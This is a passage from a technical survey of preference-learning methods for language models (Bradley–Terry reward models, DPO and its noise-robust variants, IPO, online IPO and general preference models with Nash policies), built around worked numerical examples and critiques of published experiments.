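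When pairs are drawn uniformly, a Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives. In the Borda voting rule with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. If 100 voters give A 120 points, B 130 and C 50, dividing these totals by 100 gives each candidate's expected number of wins against the other two. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that RLHF without a KL penalty always chooses the Borda winner. This holds for uniform pairs, but under other sampling policies the points depend on how often each opponent occurs.

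The Borda count reflects how many alternatives a response beats for each person, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If these users make up 80% of the total and each lose one unit of utility from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain ten, showing it raises average utility by 1.2. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so training removes it.

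With only these two responses, the Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled choices exactly, since one reward difference can match any single probability. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the reward measures average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A more flexible preference model doesn't remove this limit, because the comparisons don't record how strongly anyone prefers one response to the other.

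If the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each response's utility, the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by average utility under mild conditions. Normal noise meets these conditions, so data from the Thurstone model lead to the correct order.

Voting rules can also encourage people to misreport their preferences, as the Borda count is known to do. Suppose 20% of the population, all of whom rank the responses A, B, C, claim to prefer C to B. B's total falls from 130 to 110 points while A's stays at 120, so A wins. An annotator who wants A to win can thus help by lying about a pair that doesn't include A.

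Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured hidden context in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Raters judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless, but a reward model trained on the whole dataset isn't given the criterion. The researchers trained models that output a mean and a variance for the utility of each response, then calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the text of the prompt and response explains. It was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop when the halves are combined is the evidence for hidden context, because an r² below 1 would not by itself contradict Bradley–Terry, which also allows for random scatter.

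Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data affected which responses a standard reward model favoured. On jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. Using a pessimistic estimate from a model that outputs a distribution of utilities lowered the 25.1% to 13.4%, but it also lowered accuracy in predicting which of two responses people found more helpful, from 68.2% to 66.2%. These tests scored pairs of ready-made answers, so they show which answers a policy would be rewarded for but not how a trained policy would behave.

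### When only the ranking has to be right

Sun and colleagues defend reward modelling by arguing that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities to find the best response, because any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough. They replace the sigmoid with the weaker assumption that annotators pick the better of two responses at least half the time, and more reliably as the gap in true reward grows.

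This covers a wrong link function (the curve that turns a reward difference into a probability), but not the A, B, C example. Since A beats B and B beats C, A must have the highest true reward and C the lowest. The gap between A and C is then larger than the gap between B and C. Since 90% of people prefer B to C, at least 90% should prefer A to C, but only 60% do. For the same reason, it doesn't cover cycles, or divided populations whose pooled choices look like this.

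Sun and colleagues also propose an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss, a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. With unlimited data, this classifier learns each response's win rate against the sampled opponents. It would rank A, B and C in the same order as the Bradley–Terry fit.

A correct ranking is enough for best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score, but an objective with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the reward differences. Multiplying every reward by ten preserves the order but has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by ten. For the three summaries in the first section, that would raise the probability of the best one from 0.42 to 0.999. The sizes also matter when a policy class forces a compromise between prompts, because the developer then needs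 to know how much each improvement is worth.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) drops DPO's assumption that the link function is known. For each candidate policy, the method finds the non-decreasing link function that makes the recorded choices most probable, then chooses the policy with the highest likelihood. Each response still has a single score, the policy's implicit reward.

A more flexible link does not correct the ranking in this example. With an unrestricted policy class and equal sampling, the best fit puts B slightly above A. It sets the link to one half for the small gap between them and matches the other two pairs exactly, with an average loss of 0.564 per comparison. The best fit that puts A first has a loss of 0.599. Under the second sampling policy, excluding pairs that contain the same response twice, the loss is 0.633 with B first and 0.639 with A first, so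 the best fit still ranks B first. Bradley–Terry ranked A first on those data, so here the more flexible link gives a worse ranking by majority preference.

### What the noise-corrected versions of DPO correct

Several variants of DPO address flipped labels. One is rDPO, the correction for a known flip rate η from *Provably Robust DPO*. Write ℓ(y_w, y_l) for the ordinary DPO loss on a record that shows y_w as the chosen response, and ℓ(y_l, y_w) for the loss if the record showed the opposite. The corrected loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it out, is

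$$\ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-\eta\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\eta}.$$

A recorded label is wrong with probability η. Averaging the numerator over right and wrong labels cancels the terms for the wrong order and leaves the loss on the clean label multiplied by (1 − η)² − η², which equals 1 − 2η. Dividing by the denominator removes this factor. At η = 0.5, the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information.

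Conservative DPO (cDPO) adds the second term instead of subtracting it and has no denominator. This stops the policy from becoming too confident in any one label, but it doesn't undo the bias. In the previous section's example, flipping a fifth of the labels turns an 80% preference into 68%. With unlimited data, plain DPO fits 68%, rDPO recovers 80%, and cDPO fits 61%.

Neither correction changes the ranking of A, B and C. Each moves every preference probability towards or away from one half by a common factor, so the win rates keep their order. With an unrestricted policy class and unlimited data, DPO, cDPO and rDPO all put B first under equal sampling and A first under the second sampling policy. Random flips couldn't have produced the example from Bradley–Terry preferences, because for any flip rate below one half, undoing the flips leaves A's margin over C smaller than B's.

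Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, doesn't need a flip rate. It uses an extra parameter, β′, to control how much each pair counts, and gives less weight to pairs whose recorded label is improbable under the current policy. This helps if those labels are mistakes, but the method can't distinguish mistakes from the sincere preferences of a minority.

In the label-flipping experiment in *CompassDPO*, cDPO and rDPO deteriorated more slowly than plain DPO. Dr. DPO was the strongest of the existing methods, and the paper's new method did better still. These results support using the corrections against flipped labels, the error they were designed for, but provide little evidence about preference cycles or divided populations.

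*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses a separate problem, in which a policy is trained mostly on one group's preferences and then used by people with other preferences. Its two methods, WDPO and KLDPO, optimise performance across a set of preference models around the one in the training data. They guard against a shift within that set but don't test whether one reward can describe the training population's preferences.

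### Does any violation make the data requirement jump?

The results so far assume unlimited data. In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that even the slightest departure from Bradley–Terry greatly increases the number of comparisons needed to rank n responses. Let Δ be the smallest gap between two rewards, and let γ be the largest error that the best-fitting rewards make in any pairwise probability. According to the thesis, the number of comparisons needed grows as n log n/Δ² when γ is zero, but is at least on the order of n²/γ² for any positive γ.

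The proof doesn't establish this. For two responses that are tied under the model, although people prefer one of them with probability 0.5 + γ, it derives a requirement of log n/(4γ²) comparisons. It then equates this with n²/γ² on the grounds that Δ = 1/n, but Δ doesn't appear in the first expression. The proof also keeps the original rate for every γ below Δ/n, which contradicts a jump at the smallest positive γ. A shorter, different argument in the main text gives an information bound that implies a requirement of order n²γ²/Δ², which shrinks towards zero as γ does.

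An arbitrarily small violation can't cause a jump, because N comparisons are too few to distinguish two populations whose preference probabilities differ by much less than 1/√N. A method that ranks responses correctly for one population must therefore succeed almost as often for the other. In Guo's simulation with 100 responses, 1,847 comparisons were enough when the model held. With that many comparisons, errors of 0.0001 in the pairwise probabilities would change any method's chance of success by at most about one percentage point, if those probabilities lie between 10% and 90%.

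Larger violations may still require many more comparisons. At γ = 0.01, the same simulation needed 15,329 comparisons, about eight times as many. With 500 responses, the number rose about 20-fold, from 19,412 to 387,241. These figures cover only one size of violation in an artificial task.

Guo also places real annotation between γ = 0.06 and γ = 0.14, based on published measures of agreement between annotators. But agreement doesn't measure departure from the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators split 60 to 40 for A over B, 60 to 40 for B over C and about 69 to 31 for A over C, they disagree often, but their choices follow the model almost exactly.

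The thesis also concludes that two-stage RLHF loses much less than DPO when the model is wrong, with a loss of order γ² instead of γ. The argument assumes that the class of reward models contains one very close to the true reward. But maximum likelihood picks the reward model that matches the observed win rates, not the one closest to the true reward, and DPO with an unrestricted policy class matches the same win rates.

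## IPO: optimising preferences without a preference model

IPO works directly with preference probabilities, which avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption behind two-stage RLHF and DPO. It is also designed to keep the KL penalty effective when the recorded preferences are nearly unanimous.

### One objective, two special cases

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define a family of objectives called ΨPO. With the prompt left out of the notation, the policy maximises

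$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(g^*(y,y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of a probability. The policy's response y competes against a response y′ from the sampling policy μ.

One choice for Ψ is the log odds, log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log odds of preferring y to y′ are r\*(y) − r\*(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r\*(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every y, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The objective then has the same optimum as two-stage RLHF and DPO.

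This equality can fail when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the previous section's example, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. With equal sampling, the average log odds put B ahead of A by 0.33, while the Bradley–Terry fit puts B ahead by 0.15.

IPO takes the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The first term of the objective is then the total preference.

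### Why DPO's penalty loses its force

Log odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. An objective based on log odds can therefore increase more from a small gain on a near-certain preference than from a much larger gain on an even one.

If everyone prefers y to y′, only an infinite reward difference can match the data. The best policy then never answers y′, because an infinite difference divided by any β is still infinite. The table shows the probability of answering y when there are only two responses and both the anchor and the sampling policy give them equal probability. The scales of β and τ are not comparable, so the table is best read down each column.

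| Share preferring y | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.535 | 0.953 | 0.574 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.613 | 0.993 | 0.620 |
| 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.715 | 0.993 | 0.622 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.622 |

Recorded preferences are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. A single comparison is always unanimous, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that one comparison per prompt is common. A method that treats such records as the true preferences overfits, however large the KL weight.

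With an 80% preference, this is an estimation error that more records for the same pair would correct. The argument also depends on treating each response separately and running training to the end. In practice, all responses share the language model's parameters, and developers can stop training early.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on three responses and three records: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. Over ten repetitions of 18,000 training steps, DPO always converged to answering a, at every τ they tried (τ is also their symbol for DPO's β). IPO stayed near the anchor when τ was large. With a uniform anchor, its exact solution gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1.

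In theory, two-stage RLHF has the same weakness, since its reward model minimises the same loss. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit the data best. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference policy, and that DPO lacks this protection because it trains no reward model.

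Another of their tests is less convincing. It uses four responses, the last of which beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favoured this response but DPO favoured the first. They attribute DPO's choice to the first response's 99% win rate against the second. But if all pairs are equally common, the first response's overall win rate is 50% and the fourth's is 69%. With unlimited data and a uniform anchor, DPO ranks responses by overall win rate, as IPO does, so both should favour the fourth. The difference must have come from the sample of comparisons or the training run.

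### The squared loss

IPO's objective has the same form as the second stage of RLHF, with a win rate in place of the reward. Write w(y) for the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. The derivation in the first section then gives the optimum directly:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\tau},\qquad w(y)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,g^*(y,y').$$

A developer could estimate the win rates and then use reinforcement learning, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues avoid both steps. They start from the quantity that DPO multiplies by β and puts inside the sigmoid:

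$$h_\pi(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}{\pi(y')\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

At the optimum, h(y, y′) equals (w(y) − w(y′))/τ for every pair. A developer who knew the win rates could find the optimum by minimising the average squared difference between the two sides of this equation.

The dataset doesn't contain win rates, only single choices. Let I be 1 if the person preferred y to y′ and 0 otherwise. IPO minimises

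$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\big(h_\pi(y,y')-I/\tau\big)^2\Big].$$

This looks like a mistake, since for a given pair I averages g\*(y, y′) and not w(y) − w(y′). The discrepancies cancel over all pairs, however. Write u(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h is u(y) − u(y′). When both squares are expanded, the two losses share the term h², and only the product of h with its target can make them differ in a way that depends on the policy. With the win rates as the target, the average of that product is

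$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u(y)-u(y'))(w(y)-w(y'))\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}[u(y)w(y)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[u(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[w(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[u(y)(2w(y)-1)\big],$$

because the average win rate under μ is one half. With the recorded choice as the target, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u(y)-u(y'))\,I\big]=\mathbb{E}[u(y)w(y)]-\mathbb{E}\big[u(y')(1-w(y'))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[u(y)(2w(y)-1)\big].$$

The two are equal (both omit the common factor 1/τ), so the raw choices lead to the same policy as the unknown win rates would.

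Each record also supplies the comparison in reverse order, with I = 0 and the sign of h switched. Averaging the two squares gives, up to a constant, the loss that developers use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)}\left[\Big(h_\pi(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right].$$

Every record thus has the same target, a gap of 1/(2τ) in favour of the chosen response. If 80% of people prefer y, the target for h(y, y′) is 1/(2τ) in 80% of the records and −1/(2τ) in the other 20%. The total loss is lowest at the average of these targets, 0.3/τ, which gives the 0.574 in the table at τ = 1. IPO's loss on a record rises once the gap passes its target, whereas DPO's keeps falling as the gap widens.

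### What the tick covers

This derivation does not specify how g\* depends on the two responses, and IPO does not need a network to predict people's choices. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) therefore calls IPO "preference model free". With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy class, the policy that minimises the loss also maximises the IPO objective, even if preferences contain cycles. This justifies the tick that Xu and colleagues give IPO for robustness to a wrong preference model.

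If the policy class is too small, minimising the squared loss selects the policy whose gaps fit best over the sampled pairs, which may not be the policy with the highest objective value.

The cancellation also requires the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently from the same policy. If the comparison of C with A is left out of the previous section's three-way cycle, IPO ranks A first and C last, even though C beats A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking.

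μ must also cover every response the anchor can produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which μ never produces the third. Minimising the loss fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities but does not determine the third. If everybody prefers the first response to the second and τ = 1, a policy with probabilities 0.616, 0.374 and 0.010 has the same loss as one with 0.006, 0.004 and 0.990.

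*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) uses this to criticise IPO's regularisation. The loss keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near the anchor's ratio but doesn't keep each probability near its own anchor value, and real datasets almost always have too few pairs to constrain the individual probabilities. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that without sufficient coverage, a policy can minimise the IPO loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the anchor. IPO therefore fixes the overfitting on pairs in the dataset but doesn't stop the policy from moving far from the anchor on responses outside it.

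### The target depends on who generated the data

The win rate w(y) is an average over opponents from μ, so a different μ can give a different best policy. The table shows the solution for the A, B, C preferences with a uniform anchor and τ = 0.1.

| Source of the opponents | Win rates of A, B, C | IPO policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 0.567, 0.600, 0.333 | 0.40, 0.56, 0.04 |
| A and B 0.45 each, C 0.10 | 0.555, 0.495, 0.275 | 0.62, 0.34, 0.04 |

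The favourite changes from B to A, as it did under the Bradley–Terry fit. So although IPO does not assume a preference model, its favourite still depends on the data source.

In voting theory, A is called a Condorcet winner because it beats every other candidate head-to-head. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no fixed sampling policy makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences that has one, although some sampling policy does so for any particular set. For example, if nearly all the sampled responses are A, then A wins about half its comparisons, while B and C each win about 40%. Choosing such a policy requires some knowledge of which response is best, but the proof suggests that sampling better responses more often is enough.

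For any number of responses above two, the paper constructs preferences with a definite order for which a suitable μ can make IPO rank the best response in any position except last. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model avoid this problem because they are strongly transitive, meaning that the margin between the first and third of any three responses is at least as large as either of the other two margins. The paper proves that IPO ranks responses correctly under every sampling policy when preferences are strongly transitive. The preferences in the example aren't, because B beats C by more than A does.

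Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, how strongly IPO favours the better responses depends on how often each response is sampled. Take the three summaries from the first section, where people prefer A to B and B to C by two to one. With a uniform anchor and τ = 0.1, IPO makes A 5.1 times as likely as B if A makes up 80% of the sampled responses and the others 10% each. If C makes up the 80% instead, IPO makes A only 4.1 times as likely as B. DPO's solution is the same in both cases because the reward difference doesn't depend on the sampling distribution μ, so the Bradley–Terry assumption gives DPO an advantage over IPO in this example.

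*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a small experiment on this dependence. The researchers generated 10,000 pairs from each of two sampling policies and labelled them all with the same preference function. Switching to a policy skewed towards one response changed the solutions of both DPO and IPO. The theoretical solution of SRPO, the paper's own method, doesn't depend on the sampling policy. Its results changed only slightly, because the dataset was finite.

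### Sampling from the current policy

The dependence on old data is not inevitable, because a developer can draw new pairs from the policy during training. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, call this online IPO. The loss is unchanged, but both responses come from the current policy π. Training can only come to rest at a policy that satisfies

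$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,g^*(y,y')\right).$$

This is the IPO solution with π as its own opponent. It is the best reply to itself in a two-player game where each player maximises its probability of winning minus a KL penalty, so it is the Nash policy of the regularised game. In the A, B, C example with a uniform anchor and τ = 0.1, it gives the three responses probabilities of 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07. A is now the most likely response, whichever policy produced the original dataset.

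Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average online IPO update has the same direction as the self-play update, which improves a policy against a copy of itself. This result depends on IPO's loss and doesn't hold for online DPO. With two possible responses, a policy that is stable under online IPO is also stable under online DPO only if people are indifferent between the two responses.

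Xu and colleagues' table marks offline IPO, which learns from recorded human choices, as robust to a wrong preference model. In the online IPO experiments, a trained preference model judged each new pair, because asking people throughout training would be impractical. Online IPO in this form therefore depends on a fitted preference model, as the general-preference methods do, and an error in that model changes the target.

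The theorem identifies where training can come to rest but does not guarantee that it gets there. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies a process that solves the IPO problem completely in each round and then uses the result to collect the next round's data. Let λ be the weight of the current policy in the sampling mixture and α its weight in the anchor. For a three-way cycle in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + a, the policy oscillates and doesn't settle if

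$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1.$$

Suppose the winning probability is two thirds, all new data come from the current policy, and the anchor is fixed. The policy then oscillates if τ is below about 0.096. A separate theorem in the paper guarantees convergence if τ is above about 0.144. If the anchor is always the latest policy (α = 1), the process is unstable at any τ.

When preferences are strongly transitive and α = 1, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response. A fixed component in the anchor prevents total collapse, but the policy still becomes more concentrated as λ/(τ(1 − α)) grows. The paper recommends larger τ, some data from a fixed source and a stronger tie to a fixed anchor.

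The researchers checked these predictions using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. They built tables of preferences among four responses. Of these tables, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 were strongly transitive. Stronger feedback from the current policy increased oscillations in the cyclic tables and concentration in the transitive ones. These were simulations, not tests on trained language models. The cycles arose because the researchers picked an attribute at random for each pair, so the experiment doesn't show how often people's own choices form cycles.

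### How IPO has performed

Calandriello and colleagues report the most favourable results. They trained 770-million-parameter summarisation models, used a 3-billion-parameter preference model to label new pairs, and had PaLM 2, another language model, judge the final summaries. Each result averages nine match-ups between training runs, with 2,000 prompts per match-up.

| Opponent | How often online IPO won | Standard deviation |
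|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | 2.4 points |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 3.8 points |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 3.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 79.1% | 1.2 points |

IPO-MD is a variant of online IPO that samples from a mixture of the current policy and the anchor. The difference between online IPO and IPO-MD is within the noise. Nash-MD-PG is a policy-gradient method for finding a Nash policy.

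The win over online DPO is the more informative result, because the researchers searched the same five values of τ for both methods. They chose the reinforcement learning baseline separately, after 10,000 training steps, and then picked the versions of the other methods, from up to 30,000 steps, that did best against it. The 79.1% therefore probably overstates IPO's advantage over two-stage RLHF. Online IPO and DPO also did much better than their offline versions, although the researchers note that starting from a model already trained to summarise favoured online training.

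In the same experiments, the best τ was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. The two methods performed similarly at small values of τ, but IPO deteriorated faster at larger ones. This follows from IPO's solution, because two win rates can differ by at most 1. IPO can therefore change the odds between two responses, relative to the anchor, by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1 and 1.2 at τ = 5. DPO has no such limit, so a benchmark that uses the same τ for both methods may hold IPO too close to the anchor.

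Published formulas for IPO's loss set different targets for β times the gap. Raheja and Pochhi use 1, while *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* uses one half, so the same β produces a gap twice as large under the first formula.

Poor tuning doesn't explain all of IPO's weak results. *PORT* (2024) compared offline methods on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics problems, after tuning each one extensively. DPO solved 58.9% and IPO 56.4%. The test has about 1,300 problems, so the 2.5-point gap could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that IPO is better.

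The training pairs in *PORT* also differ from those in IPO's derivation. *PORT* created the rejected answers by corrupting digits, so the two responses in a pair weren't independent draws from one policy. The uncorrupted answer was always preferred, so there were no cycles or divided opinions for IPO to handle better than DPO. IPO's stronger regularisation should help when preferences are this certain, but it brought no measurable benefit here.

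## General preference models and Nash policies

IPO does not use a preference model, but it still favours whichever response does best against the sampling policy. "General preference" methods replace the Bradley–Terry model with a preference model that can represent cycles, make a Nash policy the goal, or do both. No other policy beats a Nash policy more than half the time.

In the A, B, C example, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. Neither change alone is enough in this example. The table shows the response a developer gets with equal sampling and no KL penalty.

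| Preference model | Goal: highest total preference | Goal: Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | B | B |
| Exact preference function | B | A |

The Bradley–Terry fit predicts that only 46% of people prefer A to B. B therefore beats both alternatives in the fitted model, and the Nash policy for that model is to answer B. With the exact preference function, B still has the highest total preference, so maximising total preference also selects B. The developer gets A, which a majority prefers to each of the others, only by using both the exact preference function and the Nash policy.

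### Representing responses by vectors

The most direct general preference model is a language model that reads both responses together. Munos and colleagues give it a text and two summaries, ask which summary is better, and train it on people's answers. Zhang and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs of the model, and the prediction can change with the order of the two responses.

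Their general preference model (GPM) reads one response at a time and outputs a vector. In the simplest version, the vector has two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and the score of y over y′ is

$$s(y,y')=v_1(y)\,v_2(y')-v_2(y)\,v_1(y').$$

The predicted probability that people prefer y to y′ is σ(s), where s is the score. Swapping the responses changes the sign of the score, so the two predicted probabilities always sum to 1. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 100 runs of the language model, followed by simple arithmetic. Longer vectors consist of several pairs of numbers, and the score is the sum of the pairs' contributions.

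If v₂ is 1 for every response, the score is v₁(y) − v₁(y′), which is the Bradley–Terry model with v₁ as the reward. Letting both numbers vary makes cycles possible. If three responses have vectors of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, the score of each response against the next one around the circle is sin 120° ≈ 0.87, so each beats the next with probability 70%. A single reward can't produce this cycle, because each response would need a higher reward than the next, and therefore a higher reward than itself.

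Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2k numbers can reproduce any table of log odds among k responses. The preferences among A, B and C need only two numbers per response. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (5.42, 0.405) for B and (0, 0.405) for C give scores of 0.405, 0.405 and 2.20, which are the log odds of 60%, 60% and 90%.

But a language model can produce far more responses than a vector has numbers, and the vectors in the experiments had at most eight. Eight numbers per response can't reproduce every possible preference table for ten responses. The researchers also scaled each vector to length 1 to keep training stable, and learned a separate scale for each prompt. With two numbers per response, this scaling rules out the A, B, C preferences, because a model that matched both 60% preferences could predict at most 69% for B over C. Vectors with more numbers remove this obstacle, but a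 GPM can still be misspecified.

### How the vectors performed

Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses scored on several attributes. In one, the preferences cycle through instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. They trained a GPM and a Bradley–Terry reward model on each dataset, starting from the same 2-billion-parameter language model. The GPM correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets, while the reward model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

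The paper describes the reward model's performance as random guessing, which is too harsh for three of the four results. Any single reward must misjudge at least one comparison in a three-way cycle, so its accuracy on the cycle can't exceed 66.7%. The test comparisons also came from the same datasets as the training comparisons. The experiment therefore confirms that the vectors can express cycles and that training can find them, but it provides little evidence of how often people's preferences are cyclic.

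On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the gain depended on the size of the language model.

| | Bradley–Terry, 2 billion | Best GPM, 2 billion | Bradley–Terry, 8 billion | Best GPM, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.3% | 79.6% | 88.6% | 93.6% |
| Harder chat | 63.4% | 75.7% | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| Safety | 85.7% | 85.3% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Reasoning | 83.0% | 88.6% | 96.5% | 95.4% |
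| Average | 74.9% | 82.3% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

The "best" GPM is the one whose vector length gave the highest average on the benchmark itself, so its score is slightly inflated. Most RewardBench tasks involve picking the better of two responses to a prompt. A scalar reward can in principle get all of these right, so the gains probably come from easier training or better generalisation rather than from the ability to represent cyclic preferences.

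The researchers then used both kinds of model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, and GPT-4 Turbo judged its answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. After three rounds of training, the policies trained with a GPM had win rates 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points higher than those trained with a Bradley–Terry model in all four comparisons. But their answers were also up to 65% longer. With win rates corrected for length, the GPM policies did worse in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. These results therefore don't show that a better preference model produced better answers.

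### Why the preference model has to be right

General-preference methods are plug-in methods. They fit a preference model ĝ and then optimise a policy as if ĝ were the true preference function g\*. The second step does not correct errors from the first, which is why Xu and colleagues give GPM a cross under "wrong preference model", even though its preference models are flexible.

If ĝ is within ε of g\* for every pair of responses, no policy beats the Nash policy for ĝ with probability above ½ + ε under the true preferences g\*, because none beats it more than half the time under ĝ. In the A, B, C example, the Bradley–Terry fit is off by about 14 percentage points on each pair, so the bound is about 64%. The fit leads to answering B, which loses to A 60% of the time. If the error had been smaller than 10 points on every pair, the Nash policy would still have been to answer A.

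The tick for a wrong reference policy comes from how the preference model is trained. Its inputs are the two responses and its target is the recorded choice. The sampling policy affects how often a pair appears in the data, but not the right prediction for that pair. A developer who wants a response's win rate can average ĝ over opponents that the sampling policy generated. Neither step uses the sampling policy's probabilities, so a mistaken estimate of them has no effect.

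Munos and colleagues argue that the data distribution affects a reward model but has essentially no effect on a preference model. Their argument depends on unlimited data and a model that can fit each pair separately. A Bradley–Terry model is also a preference model, and its prediction for A over B changed from 46% to 56% when the sampling policy changed. A vector model that is too small for the preferences must fit some pairs at the expense of others, so its predictions can depend on the data distribution too. If a pair never appears in the data, even a perfectly flexible model's prediction for that pair may be wrong.

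### A game between two policies

Write g\*(π, π′) for the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. Munos and colleagues define the goal as

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;g^{*}(\pi,\pi').$$

One player chooses π and the other chooses π′, each trying to beat the other. Because both have the same options, neither can guarantee a win rate above one half. A solution always exists, though it may be a mixture of responses, and it loses to any policy at most half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that such a policy is also called a von Neumann winner.

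In the A, B, C example, a policy that always answers A wins against an opponent π′ with probability

$$0.5\,\pi'(A)+0.6\,\pi'(B)+0.6\,\pi'(C),$$

which is never below one half. Any policy that sometimes answers B or C loses to A more than half the time. Always answering A is therefore the only Nash policy. The sampling policy μ doesn't appear in the calculation, so it has no effect on the answer as long as the developer knows g\* for every pair.

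Total preference replaces the worst opponent with μ. The difference between the win rates of B and A is then

$$w(B)-w(A)=-0.1\,\mu(A)-0.1\,\mu(B)+0.3\,\mu(C)=0.4\,\mu(C)-0.1.$$

B has a higher total preference than A whenever C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses, no matter how the rest are divided between A and B. This happens even when people's preferences are known perfectly. The Nash policy always answers A.

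The policy step that Zhang and colleagues use shows how the two goals can be confused. It raises the probability of responses with a high average score against the current policy, and it estimates this average from several sampled responses per prompt. The scores are log odds, so the objective favours B over A by 0.33 against a fixed opponent that gives the three responses equal probability. But the opponent changes after each round. As C disappears from the current policy, B loses its advantage, and the average of the policies from all rounds approaches A, the Nash policy for the scores.

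Munos and colleagues also observe that maximising reward can conflict with maximising preference even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Suppose one policy always gives a response with reward 0, and another gives a response with reward 5 in 30% of cases and a response with reward −1 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average reward, 0.8, but people prefer its response only 49% of the time. The conflict disappears with an unrestricted policy class, because always giving the reward-5 response is best by both measures. The conflict matters when a small policy class or a limit on the KL divergence forces a choice between imperfect policies.

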